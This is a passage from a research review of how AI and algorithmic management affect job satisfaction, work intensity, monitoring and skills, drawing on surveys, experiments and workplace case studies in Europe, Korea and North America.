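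Employees' satisfaction may depend on how much their firm uses AI. *Curse or Blessing?*, by Schulz, Bendig and colleagues in the Journal of Management Studies, examines 509 large American firms between 2009 and 2020. They measured adoption by how much managers talked about AI in calls with financial analysts, and satisfaction by 2.4 million employee reviews on Glassdoor. Satisfaction rose with adoption at first and then fell, though the decline began later in firms that were used to experimenting. In interviews, employees welcomed AI that filtered information or checked for errors, but became sceptical when it dictated how they worked or overruled their judgement.

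The rise and fall in satisfaction is plausible, but both measures are indirect. Managers may talk about AI to impress investors, and the people who post reviews are not typical employees. A firm that talks about AI constantly may also be cutting costs or reorganising, which would lower satisfaction anyway.

In Finland, by contrast, the people who relied on AI most were the most engaged. Both results can be right. The Finnish question about reliance probably picked out people who use AI as a tool more than people who have to follow its instructions. An employee overruled by a system lowers her firm's average rating, but she might not call AI essential to her own work.

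### Do contented and autonomous workers adopt AI first?

If people in good jobs get AI first, any comparison of users with non-users will make AI look better for workers than it is. In the example below, AI has no effect on anyone's satisfaction. Each kind of job has 100 people, and those with more autonomy are more satisfied and more likely to use AI.

| | AI users | Non-users | Satisfaction of each person |
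|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs with a lot of autonomy | 40 | 60 | 8 |
| Jobs with little autonomy | 10 | 90 | 6 |
| Average satisfaction | 7.6 | 6.8 | |

Users come out 0.8 points ahead, and the whole gap comes from the jobs they already had.

There is good evidence that workers who already have autonomy are more likely to use AI. Henseke found that Europeans with more say in workplace decisions were more likely to use AI than others in equally exposed occupations, as were those whose tasks involve more abstract thinking. Control over the order, method and speed of one's own tasks also predicted use, but not once the analysis included the other characteristics. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,257 employees, found that autonomy and variety of skills were the most consistent predictors of use. Each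 employee answered only once, so AI might have increased the users' autonomy instead. That would not explain Henseke's finding about workplace decisions, because using a chatbot is unlikely to give anyone more say in them.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports that, in a survey of Korean workers, more motivated people were about 6 percentage points more likely to use generative AI, after allowing for occupation, education and income. This is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the higher engagement in Finland, since employees who were already enthusiastic may be more likely to volunteer to try new tools.

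In the Finnish data, selection seems to explain most of the link between AI use and job satisfaction. Workers who didn't use AI but whose colleagues did were 0.10 points more satisfied than workers in workplaces without it, compared with 0.13 points for users. The non-users' higher satisfaction can't come from using AI. Firms that introduce AI early probably offer better jobs overall, and both gaps mostly disappear after adjustment.

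None of these studies measured satisfaction before people started using AI, so none shows directly that satisfied people adopt it first. Selection can also work in the other direction, since distressed people may turn to chatbots for company or advice. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress, loneliness* cites an American study in which people who used AI more had more symptoms of poor mental health, but only about half of the daily users in that study used AI for work.

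The German study is less vulnerable to this problem because it follows the same people over time, and they can't enter the exposed group by choosing to use AI. It found no harm on average, but no clear gain in job satisfaction either. The claim that generative AI makes people happier in their jobs therefore has little support so far.

### Where the saved time goes

The Korean survey covered 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. Of these, 52% had used generative AI for work, and 37% had done so in the previous week. Those recent users estimated that it cut their working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them saved almost no time. The typical user who did save time saved most of it on a single task.

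Suh and Oh asked users to set their earlier output at 100 and estimate their current output on that scale. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, which is practically zero. If people had spent the saved time producing more, those who saved the most should have reported the biggest increases. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job, such as longer breaks or a slower pace.

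That would improve job quality. But reported leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, which accounts for just a third of the hour and a half saved. The output figures are also rough guesses, and errors in them would push the correlation towards zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and many of them said they weren't yet used to the tools.

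Henseke notes that chatbot users in Denmark, by contrast, mostly put the time they saved into other work. The difference may depend on who controls the pace of work. A salaried analyst with a fixed list of reports can finish early and slow down, but a support agent can't if her software sends her the next customer. At the American software company described earlier, agents with an AI assistant handled more chats an hour.

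In Korea, workers who saved more time with AI said it had made them more satisfied, even when their output was unchanged. On a scale from −5 to 5, saving 10% of working time was associated with a gain in satisfaction of about 0.4 points, while a 10% increase in output was associated with a gain of less than 0.1. Workers estimated both the time saved and the effect on their satisfaction, so those who like AI may have overestimated both.

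### Does AI reach the tasks people like?

Most people would rather save time on a dull task than on one they enjoy. Suh and Oh asked workers which tasks gave them a sense of achievement, and found that the share of time spent on those tasks had risen in some occupations and fallen in others.

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found a more worrying pattern in the United States. They asked 202 workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well on measures such as whether the task made them happy and whether they were free to decide how to do it. They then had a language model, GPT-4o, imitate such workers and rate 10,131 tasks. Finally, they used patents to identify computer-based tasks that AI could potentially do or speed up, and compared these with computer-based tasks it is less likely to affect.

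Tasks more exposed to AI, such as an art director's first layout, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. Less exposed tasks, such as counselling students, depended more on emotional awareness, meeting people and building relationships. If AI takes over the more exposed tasks, the remaining work will be more sociable but also more emotionally demanding, which some people would welcome and others would find exhausting.

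The model's ratings are a weak point. Adding them to the workers' ratings raised a standard measure of agreement by 0.108, but agreement still rose by 0.079 when the researchers shuffled the model's ratings among the tasks. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from judging each task correctly. A more convincing check using only the human ratings confirmed six of the seven differences between exposed and less exposed tasks, but not the one for creativity. This makes the evidence better for happiness and freedom than for creativity.

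The differences can also be small, since Ranjit and colleagues counted any difference of 0.1 points or more on a five-point scale as meaningful. They compared only computer-based tasks, so the study doesn't show that AI spares drudgery in the economy as a whole.

Exposure also doesn't show which tasks workers actually give to AI. Someone who enjoys writing can keep doing it and use AI for expense forms. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a small study of programmers, every participant agreed that AI helped with monotonous tasks, with an average score of 4.5 out of 5. This fits the European finding that AI users have less monotonous work. But ten participants disagreed that AI made them feel more fulfilled, and the average score for that statement was only 2.9.

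That choice may not last if the employer sets deadlines assuming that AI writes the first draft. A marketing specialist would then spend her time correcting the AI's ideas, even if she would rather develop her own.

### What people value besides pay

How much such changes matter depends on what people want from a job. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, the AI company where Jacobs works. A third of the workers mainly valued the work itself, because it gave them purpose, learning or a sense of contributing to society. Another 23% mainly valued the company of other people, 17% mainly valued the status, and the remaining 26% worked mainly for the pay. These shares were similar for people on high and low incomes, and for office and manual workers.

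The survey then asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to leave their job. Most would leave for their full salary, but 20% would refuse even 120% of it. People who valued the work itself typically wanted 80% of their salary to leave, while those who worked for the pay wanted 70%. After adjustment for income, occupation and other differences, the gap between the two groups' averages was only about 2 percentage points, or 5 to 6 when Jacobs accounted for people who refused every offer.

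Jacobs argues that a basic income might not make up for what people lose if AI takes their jobs. This seems right for the fifth of respondents who would refuse to leave their jobs for 120% of their salary, unless some of them doubted that the payments would last. Most people's answers suggest that a basic income could make up for the loss. Someone who would leave for 80% of her salary would give up a fifth of her income to stop working, so she values the free time more than the purpose and company she gets from the job.

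But most people affected by AI keep their jobs and get no such offer. If a chatbot answers the questions that an employee used to take to a colleague, she saves time but may lose some of the company she valued, and she gets no free time or extra pay in return. Her sense of purpose is harder to measure. Eurofound found that more than 80% of EU workers consider their work useful, but that question would not capture the loss in Gans's model, where the work is just as useful but no longer depends on the person doing it.

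## Surveys of workers managed by software

Employees can often ignore a chatbot they dislike, but not software that sets their shifts or scores their calls. Because workers don't choose algorithmic management, surveys of it are less skewed by contented workers adopting a tool first. A different problem is that employers find this software easiest to install in jobs they already time and measure, many of which were stressful before it arrived.

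Software that manages workers doesn't have to be AI. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for Eurofound, distinguishes systems that follow fixed if-then rules, which are easier to check, from systems that learn patterns from data. The review also notes that software often manages the whole job in real time on delivery and ride-hailing platforms, while in ordinary workplaces it more often supports a manager who makes the decisions.

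### Monitoring, allocating and scheduling

The three functions that surveys usually cover can have different effects on the same worker, such as a hospital porter who moves patients and samples between wards.

If software monitors a hospital porter's performance by logging the length of each trip, he can still choose his route and the order of his jobs. But he may stop doing things that the log doesn't count, such as calming a frightened patient. If managers turn the log into a target, his work becomes more intense, because he can no longer make up for a slow hour without anyone noticing. The log could also help him prove that one porter can't cover four wards.

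When software allocates a hospital worker's tasks, he loses the choice of what to do next. He may also lose the short gaps between jobs, since the program can send a new one as soon as he finishes. But he no longer has to decide which of two impatient nurses to help first, and the program may share out the heavy jobs more fairly than his colleagues did.

Scheduling software also affects workers' lives outside work. A rota that follows predicted demand may change at short notice, which makes it hard to arrange childcare. It can also make shifts more intense by cutting staff in hours that used to be quiet. But the software can grant requests for days off, and it won't miss a rest period as a person drawing up a rota in a hurry might.

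### How many employees work under it

In the European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, 19% of EU employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks and 10% said one determined their working hours. Eurofound finds that all three uses are most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport, and rare in education and construction. Clerical workers, technicians and machine operators report the most algorithmic management, though the use of software to set working hours varies less by occupation than the other two uses.

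The figures vary with the question asked. AIM-WORK, the European Commission survey that also asked about AI use, found that 37% of workers had their working hours monitored with digital tools. According to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, 24% of workers in the same survey had their working time allocated automatically, more than twice Eurofound's figure for scheduling. Some of them may have a rota that a manager writes and an app sends out, and they wouldn't say that a program decides when they work.

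Workers also can't report software they don't know about. In an EU opinion poll summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), 45% of respondents said their employer had not informed them about its use of digital technologies. The true shares of workers managed by software are therefore probably higher than the surveys suggest. Underreporting can also distort the results on well-being. An employee is more likely to notice monitoring if it costs her a bonus than if nobody looks at the data, so the people who report it may be those it affects most.

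Online platforms, which match freelancers with clients, go much further. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) is based on almost 4,000 responses from online platform workers in 15 countries. About 78% had their time tracked and 53% had their screens or keystrokes monitored. Eurofound classes 43% as working under "comprehensive control", which combines close surveillance with rankings, little choice of tasks and penalties for poor performance. More than half of the software developers were in this group. This suggests that software can closely control complex work as well as simple, repetitive work, contrary to a common assumption. Eurofound's explanation is that platforms probably split professional work into small tasks first, which resembles Braverman's account of what employers did to engineering.

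### Demands and strain

Employees under algorithmic management report higher demands on almost every measure in Eurofound's survey, from physical risks to job insecurity. The gaps are widest for work intensity, time-related demands and emotional demands. The results for job resources, such as autonomy and support, are more mixed.

Since strain means that demands exceed resources, these employees are also more likely to have strained jobs. The link is strongest for scheduling and monitoring and weakest for task allocation. Yet employees who get their tasks from a program are the most likely to say that technology has created new tasks for them, removed old ones and increased their contact with colleagues. Some of those changes may act as resources and offset the extra demands, which would explain why task allocation has a weaker link with strain.

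None of this shows that the software caused the strain. Transport firms use a lot of algorithmic management, but drivers had tight deadlines long before firms tracked their vans by satellite. Comparing drivers who have the software with drivers who don't would help, but the busiest depots may install it first, so heavier workloads could explain any difference.

### When the job is already strained

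Eurofound also asked whether algorithmic management makes a strained job harder to bear, which is a different question from whether it is more common in strained jobs. An example with invented figures shows how researchers answer the first question.

| Share of employees who are exhausted | No software monitoring | Software monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Job is not strained | 20% | 25% |
| Job is strained | 40% | 50% |

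Among employees in unstrained jobs (the top row), the exhaustion rate is 5 percentage points higher for those who are monitored. Among unmonitored employees (the left-hand column), it is 20 points higher for those in strained jobs. If the two differences simply added up, 45% of monitored employees in strained jobs would be exhausted. The table shows 50%, and statisticians call the extra 5 points an interaction.

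Eurofound found a small interaction of this kind for monitoring. Monitored employees in strained jobs were more exhausted, had more conflict between work and family, and were less engaged than the separate links with monitoring and strain would predict. A likely reason is that people cope with a strained job by making small adjustments, such as slowing down after a bad customer or leaving a form until the next day, and monitoring makes those adjustments visible and therefore risky.

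There was no such interaction for task allocation, so the bottom right-hand cell would be about what adding the separate effects gives. For scheduling, it would be slightly lower, but that result was only marginally significant and may be due to chance.

The two findings on scheduling are compatible. People with automated schedules are more likely to be in strained jobs, and this link is one of the strongest. But among people already in strained jobs, those with automated schedules are no worse off than the rest, and the software seems, if anything, to soften the effects of strain. An automated rota might be a little easier to live with than one that depends on a supervisor's mood.

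Whether there is an interaction also depends on how it is measured. In the table, exhaustion is a quarter higher with monitoring in both rows, so there is no interaction in proportional terms. The difference in percentage points is more useful to an employer. If monitoring causes the exhaustion, switching it off would spare ten in every 100 people in strained jobs and five in every 100 in other jobs.

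### Pace, breaks and several systems at once

AIM-WORK covered more kinds of algorithmic management than Eurofound did. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used it to examine how particular practices relate to a broad set of working conditions across the EU. Overall, algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress, but the size and even the direction of the associations varied by practice. Software that dictates how and how fast people carry out a task had the strongest associations with less discretion and more intense work.

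Two differences between the studies may explain why Eurofound, by contrast, found that task allocation had the weakest link with strain. First, Eurofound's question about allocation covers both software that only assigns tasks and software that also directs how workers do them, so the milder form may dilute the harm from the stricter one. For example, a driver who is only sent her next delivery can still plan the trip, but she has almost nothing to decide if the program also prescribes each turn and counts down the minutes. Second, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani looked at autonomy and stress separately, whereas Eurofound used a strain score, which can stay level when a worker loses autonomy and gains some other resource.

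They also found that conditions tend to be worse where several practices are combined than where only one is used. This makes sense in the porter's case. If software only logs his trips, he can still do the easy ones first when he is tired. If it also chooses the order, he can still ask to swap his next shift for a quieter one. If it sets the rota as well, he has few ways left to recover.

Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and Wright (2025) reported broadly similar results in an earlier report on the same survey, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe*. They found that some combinations of digital monitoring and algorithmic management had no significant link with working conditions. Conditions were generally worse for workers subject to all the forms at once, and for those subject to the forms most common in manual work.

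Software may cause the worse conditions found where more of it is used, or firms with the most tightly controlled jobs may buy the most software. The survey data can't separate these explanations because each person was questioned only once. Differences between countries make a purely technical explanation less likely, since *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) found the negative links almost only in central and eastern member states.

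### What employers report

Employers are more optimistic. A Flash Eurobarometer, a quick EU opinion poll, surveyed small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies, but not the largest firms. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to. Three-quarters believed it would improve job quality.

The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of the companies surveyed used such systems. Of those companies, 47% named customer service among their uses, 36% named performance monitoring, and 30% named logistics, planning and staff scheduling. About 15% of all the companies surveyed therefore monitor performance this way.

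On its own, the 42% figure is weak evidence of algorithmic management, since a shop with a chatbot on its website counts as a user. The summary of *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) contrasts the 42% with the nearly half of companies that distrust AI for decisions about staff. The two figures don't conflict if many of those companies use AI only to deal with customers.

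The mixture may also help explain the employers' optimism. A manager who expects AI to improve jobs may be thinking of a tool that drafts emails, while an employee who reports strain may be thinking of the program that times her. Both could be right about the same firm if, as Aloisi and De Stefano describe, managers raise their expectations because AI is supposed to save time, and employees spend that time checking and correcting what it produces.

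The companies reported that only 2% of decisions were fully automated, and 90% of the companies said that people make the decisions. That is reassuring only if the person deciding has the time, knowledge and authority to disagree with the software.

### Scored calls in British call centres

Call centres have automatically routed and recorded calls since the 1990s, but supervisors used to judge agents by listening to a sample of their calls. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, studied what changed when software began to assess every call. They found that 81.3% of the agents they surveyed in British telecoms and finance call centres worked under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis, in which software estimates the emotional tone of a conversation.

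More than 700 workers from several call centres took part in the survey in November 2025. Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. They describe the whole project as surveying and interviewing workplace representatives, which suggests that they reached workers through unions instead of drawing a random sample. People with complaints may therefore be over-represented. Any such bias matters more for the accounts of stress and unfairness, most of which come from the union representatives, than for the figure on recording. Agents know whether their calls are recorded, whatever they think of the practice.

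According to those representatives, the sentiment scores can change an agent's bonus by up to 40%. An agent with a salary of £25,000 and a bonus of £5,000 could lose up to £2,000 a year, or about 7% of her total pay.

Some agents saw their scores drop after the software arrived and could not find out why. Managers and suppliers told them that it analysed only the technical content of calls. Many representatives suspected that it also assessed tone, marked down certain accents or put neurodivergent staff at a disadvantage. Pannini and Benassi did not test the software, so these suspicions are unconfirmed. Agents who don't know what lowered their scores can't do much to raise them, and many managers seemed to understand the scoring little better than the agents did.

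In some call centres, an agent could ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while in others this was hard to arrange. Agents seemed less negative about the software where they could challenge it and a manager could correct it. Those workplaces may also have had better managers in other ways, and eight call centres are too few to tell whether human review made the difference.

Employers can use such software in other ways. At the European financial company that Fouarge and colleagues studied, trainers used the results from similar software to coach agents. Workers have a reason to fear the same information when their bonuses depend on their scores.

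### Consistency, safety and compliance

Employers have a reasonable case for scoring every call. If a supervisor listens to five calls a month from an agent who handles 80% of her calls well, then in about one month out of four, three or fewer of those calls will be good, and the agent will look much worse than she is. Software that assesses all her calls removes this bad luck. It also finds recurring problems that training could solve.

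Consistent scoring is less attractive if the software keeps making the same mistake. If it marks down one in ten of the agent's good calls because of her accent, she will score 72% instead of 80% every month, with no lucky months to make up for it. A prejudiced supervisor might do the same, but only to one team, and agents could compare their scores with those of colleagues on another. Scoring every call therefore makes a right to human review more valuable.

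Some monitoring exists because regulators require it or because mistakes would be dangerous. Eurofound notes that compliance may drive algorithmic management in financial services and transport, two of the sectors where it is most common. A haulage company has to show that its drivers take their legal rest breaks, and a bank may need a record of what its staff told a customer. This justifies keeping the records, but not everything an employer might do with them. For example, a bank can store calls for the regulator without scoring them for tone or linking the scores to pay.

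People accept digital technology at work most readily when it is used for safety. In the poll that *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* summarises, 67% of Europeans had a positive view of using it to improve workers' safety, while 63% had a negative view of using it to monitor workers. Many safety systems also monitor workers. A helmet that detects dangerous gas or signs of fatigue, for example, has to monitor its wearer.

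### An experiment with human and AI supervision

In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) tested how people judge a job when the monitoring is only for safety. She ran the experiment in October and November 2025 with 2,172 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch population. She registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for an interesting result.

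All participants read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker in a large factory with protective equipment, safety training and friendly colleagues. They rated from 1 to 7 how satisfied the worker was likely to be and how meaningful and socially useful the worker would find the job. They then read that the factory was introducing a system to watch continuously for faulty machines, missing equipment and signs of fatigue, and to give advice such as taking a break. Participants were randomly assigned to descriptions in which the system consisted of trained human supervisors, AI, or both, with all other details the same. They then rated the job again.

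The table gives the differences from human supervision in standard deviations.

| Rating | AI only | AI with human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness of the job | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Social value of the job | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Respect for workers' dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Respect for workers' privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| Effectiveness of the system | No significant difference | No significant difference |

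Nikolova had expected the combined system to fall somewhere between the other two, because a person would still interpret the information and talk to the workers. It did no better than AI alone on most measures. People rated all three systems as about equally effective, so their objection to AI was not that it would work badly.

The effects on the job itself are small. If the ratings varied as much after the change as before, 0.15 standard deviations is about a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. The effects on dignity and privacy are about three to four times as large, but Nikolova decided to analyse them only after the experiment, so they deserve a little more caution. The differences are between one new system and another, so they don't show that AI monitoring would make the job worse than it was with no new system.

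People did not think the worker should earn more to make up for the AI. The estimated effect on the pay they considered fair was close to zero with AI alone and slightly negative with the combined system. If employers think the same way, wages won't rise to compensate for this kind of loss, so it won't be visible in pay data.

The experiment's main limitation is that nobody in it was monitored. The participants guessed how a fictional worker would feel, and people often overestimate how much a change will bother someone who has time to get used to it. Only about half of the participants were working, but that seems to matter less, because the effects on satisfaction, meaning and social value did not differ significantly between them and the rest. The experiment also covered only one factory job and a system that gave safety advice. Software that affects pay might provoke a stronger reaction.

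Random assignment still makes this study better evidence of cause than the surveys, though only on how people judge such jobs. The result suggests that some of the dislike of algorithmic management comes from the AI monitoring itself, not only from the kinds of workplace that adopt it.

The result seems to contradict the one from the British call centres, where a human reviewer made agents less hostile to the software, but the people in the two systems had different jobs. In the Dutch factory, the supervisors joined a system in which AI still watched everyone all day, and workers had no penalties to appeal. In the call centres, a manager could overturn a score that was about to cost an agent money. A person who can correct the software protects workers from its mistakes but doesn't give them back any privacy.

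## Case studies inside workplaces

*Automation and Work Through a Qualitative Lens* (Krzywdzinski, 2026) describes a case from a study by Lammi. A Swedish insurance company introduced software that assigned each task to a particular employee. Employees had been sharing files whenever someone was absent or needed help, but the new system restricted access to those files. Productivity fell, and managers changed the system so that it assigned tasks to whole teams, which then divided the work themselves. A survey could have recorded that software now assigned the work, but not why the original system failed.

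In a case study, researchers interview people at a workplace, read its documents and often watch the work, sometimes for a year or more. They can see who takes on which tasks after a tool is introduced, and they sometimes find that a firm has adopted a tool its staff don't use. At a Finnish machine builder, a program took over the cost calculations engineers had done for each quotation. The engineers kept using their own method alongside the program, soon showed that some of its prices were out of date, and gradually stopped using it.

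Researchers who stay long enough may also see an effect reverse. A Norwegian energy company expected an AI trading tool to leave its traders with fewer tasks and less need for skill. The tool proved unreliable, and the traders spent a lot of time correcting it. The company eventually retrained them and returned more control to them, so an early survey and a late one would have found opposite effects.

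Researchers need the employer's permission to study a workplace, and a firm whose new system is making people miserable has little reason to give it. Interviewees who depend on the firm for their wages may also be careful about what they say. Even a frank account of one workplace can't show how common its problems are elsewhere.

### Seventy-seven studies of automation

Krzywdzinski, of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, addressed the last problem by combining many case studies. He searched two databases for English-language social science articles published from 2000 to 2024 and found 4,794 records. After screening titles and abstracts, he read 306 articles in full and kept 77. He excluded forecasts, laboratory experiments, and studies of ride-hailing and delivery platforms where software manages people without automating their work. The most common kind of study covered about two companies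 in depth, with 17 interviews at each.

He then classified each study by whether automation had raised or lowered the skill that jobs required.

| Studies of | Skill requirements rose | Fell | Unchanged or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 26 | 10 | 15 |
| Professionals | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Clerical workers | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Service and sales workers | 1 | 1 | 2 |

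Upskilling was therefore more than twice as common as deskilling. How often both happened in the same workplace is unclear, because Krzywdzinski grouped mixed results with no change. He also counted a study as showing upskilling if most employees needed more skill, even if a small group needed less.

More studies found that skill requirements rose than fell, but this result depends partly on where the studies were done. Of the 77 studies, 25 came from Scandinavia, and none of the Northern European studies in the count found a fall in skill requirements. Elsewhere, studies that found a rise outnumbered those that found a fall by less than two to one. Only 11 studies came from Asia, where much of the world's new machinery is.

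Some of the upskilling may be a composition effect. The clearest upskilling came from robotic process automation, software that does repetitive data entry. It raised skill requirements in six studies and lowered them in one. Most studies of this software also found that employment fell, so the average job may require more skill mainly because the people who did the data entry have left. Higher skill requirements alongside fewer jobs fit Autor and Thompson's theory.

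Krzywdzinski suggests that clerical, service and sales workers lose out from automation. This fits polarisation theory, but it is based on nine classified studies, four of which found a fall in skill requirements. The results on workload are more evenly divided, with 13 studies reporting a rise, 10 a fall and six no clear change.

### What went with better jobs

The same kind of technology often had different effects at different firms, partly because of a few management decisions. Cagliano and colleagues compared 19 Italian manufacturers. Firms that automated single workstations usually left people with the remaining manual work, which needed little skill and gave them little autonomy. Firms that reorganised the whole production process around shared data cut some jobs, but the workers who stayed had to learn to analyse the data.

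Barker and Jewitt studied robots in two plants. In a glass factory, a robot took over part of the job of brushing oil onto hot moulds, so workers spent less time in the heat and more on planning and maintenance. In a waste-sorting plant, managers used the robot as a benchmark for how fast people should work, which made the job more intense and stressful.

Managers' goals also mattered. In eight warehouses studied by Berkers and colleagues, robots made jobs simpler and more intense where managers wanted only efficiency, but skill requirements mostly rose where managers also wanted better jobs.

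Krzywdzinski concludes that involving workers in the introduction of a technology promotes upskilling. His own counts support a narrower claim.

| | Workers took part | Study doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill requirements rose | 8 of 16 studies | 18 of 35 |
| Skill requirements fell | 1 of 16 | 9 of 35 |
| Workload rose | 2 of 8 | 11 of 21 |

Skill requirements rose in about half the studies whether or not workers took part. Where workers did take part, skill requirements seldom fell and workload rose less often. Some of the other studies may not have mentioned participation that did occur, and employers who consult their staff may have been planning better jobs from the start.

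These cases support Zuboff's view that employers have a choice, and they suggest when employers choose to create better jobs. Managers aimed for job quality when they were short of workers, when the old work strained people's bodies or when labour was strong enough to insist on it. Small manufacturers in Ohio did so because they had no automation experts and needed their skilled workers to get the machines running. They automated gradually, in ways that helped those workers. If this is typical, Braverman's account should fit best where workers are easy to replace and the firm can install the system without them.

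### AI in banks and factories

The largest collection of case studies on AI is the OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Milanez, 2023), which draws on nearly 100 case studies of finance and manufacturing firms in eight countries. It came out five months after ChatGPT, so it describes earlier tools, such as image recognition for inspecting products and software for predicting when a machine will break down.

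Firms reorganised jobs more often than they eliminated them. Skill requirements often stayed the same, rose in a significant share of cases, and fell in a few cases, all in manufacturing. Workers reported less tedium and safer conditions, but also more intense work, because managers raised targets and the remaining tasks were harder. Pay mostly didn't change.

The firms had agreed to take part, and several of those named, including Accenture, Fujitsu and Siemens, sell AI systems or services. The case studies therefore probably make job quality look somewhat better than it is. The reports of intensified work are more convincing, though, because such firms had no obvious reason to volunteer them.

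Petzlberger (2026) presented the Austrian part of the project at a conference three years later. The presentation covers the original research, so it can't show how those firms have changed since. Its main findings match those of the wider study, but it gives more detail on why none of the Austrian firms reported mass layoffs.

At a pharmaceutical company, image recognition took over one of an assembly-line worker's many tasks, so the company still needed the worker. A manufacturer found it could increase sales without hiring at the same rate. An insurer kept staff who could index documents by hand because it didn't yet trust the AI to do it alone. One interviewee expected to need this human backup less the longer the system ran without trouble.

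The insurer was keeping its staff only until the AI proved itself. Researchers who visited during that period would find no job losses from AI, and would have to return to see whether that lasted. The OECD's finding of stable employment is therefore good evidence about the first years after adoption but weaker evidence about later years.

Petzlberger also traces the greater intensity partly to lost "mental breaks", the same loss as in the call-centre example.

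### Cancer specialists and a planning tool

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to follow the same professionals using an AI tool for a year. It covered cancer specialists in a five-site North American hospital system who had begun using a program that drafts radiation treatment plans. A plan has to direct enough radiation at the tumour while sparing the healthy organs around it. Dosimetrists draw up the plans, physicists manage the machines, and doctors guide the treatment.

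The researchers worked with 42 people, including eight administrators. They held 24 interviews, five workshops, and 52 sessions in which they observed people thinking aloud as they worked.

In the first months with the program, planning became 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But a senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." A dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two, because the program's plan looked good enough. A physicist noticed that the program's suggestions had all begun to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect.

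After nine months, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to plan without the program, they took longer than they used to. Several clinicians feared becoming "AI babysitters", and some had begun to doubt their own judgement when they disagreed with the program, which reduced their control over decisions that were still formally theirs.

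This is a detailed account of how reliance can grow while every official measure improves, but it is weak evidence that skill declined. The planning exercise was informal and involved only a couple of people. The researchers report no timings from before the program arrived, and they had no comparison group working without it. The workshops may also have influenced what people noticed. After one doctor warned about losing their instincts, others recalled near-misses they had never connected with loss of skill. They may have recognised a real problem or reinterpreted ordinary mistakes.

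Partway through the study, the researchers added a feature that showed clinicians how and why colleagues had changed earlier plans. Participants said the feature made them less inclined to accept the program's plan automatically. The results from the later months therefore reflect both the program and the researchers' attempt to improve it.

One administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good. The question was fair, since plan quality stayed acceptable and the researchers saw no errors in the early months. Whether there is a problem depends on what happens with unusual patients and when failures occur. Experienced doctors said they ignored the program when a patient's anatomy was unusual, but less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even in complex cases. As in the colonoscopy study, a decline in attention could explain part of what people described, but the slower planning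 by hand looks more like a lack of practice.

A few people found their own ways to keep practising. One made at least one plan a week without the program. Another logged a weekly manual session as quality assurance for the AI, which gave him an official reason to do it. Bainbridge recommended something similar for plant operators, but here individuals had to find the time themselves, and one administrator said the hospital's board wanted productivity to rise by 20%.

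### Trainees who lose their turn

The dosimetrists had learned to plan by hand before the program arrived, but Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) shows what can happen to people who haven't yet learned their work. Beane spent two years observing conventional and robotic surgery at five sites and interviewed surgeons at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

In open surgery, a surgeon needs another pair of hands. A trainee starts by holding back tissue, moves on to stitching, and gradually does longer parts of the operation. With a surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console and controls the instruments alone. The trainee can watch, but the surgeon no longer needs her to do much. The surgeon can still hand over the controls, but a trainee is slower and makes more mistakes, so the surgeon is under pressure to keep her turn short.

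Only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot, using methods that hospitals discouraged or overlooked. They specialised in robotic surgery early and got less general training as a result. They also practised on simulators, studied recorded operations, and took on difficult work with little supervision. This approach suits people who are confident and have spare time, and it exposes patients to more risk than operating under supervision does.

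The robot augments the surgeon's work, since it doesn't operate by itself, but the trainee loses the work that used to teach her. Researchers who studied only the surgeon's job would see an improvement. The study also shows that trainees can lose practice without losing their jobs, since the hospitals kept employing them.

Software may be having a similar effect on office work. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and held 53 interviews, and that some engineers worried about losing skills. One engineer told Anthropic that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often". Juniors may be getting good answers faster, but they miss what a senior colleague would have added without being asked.

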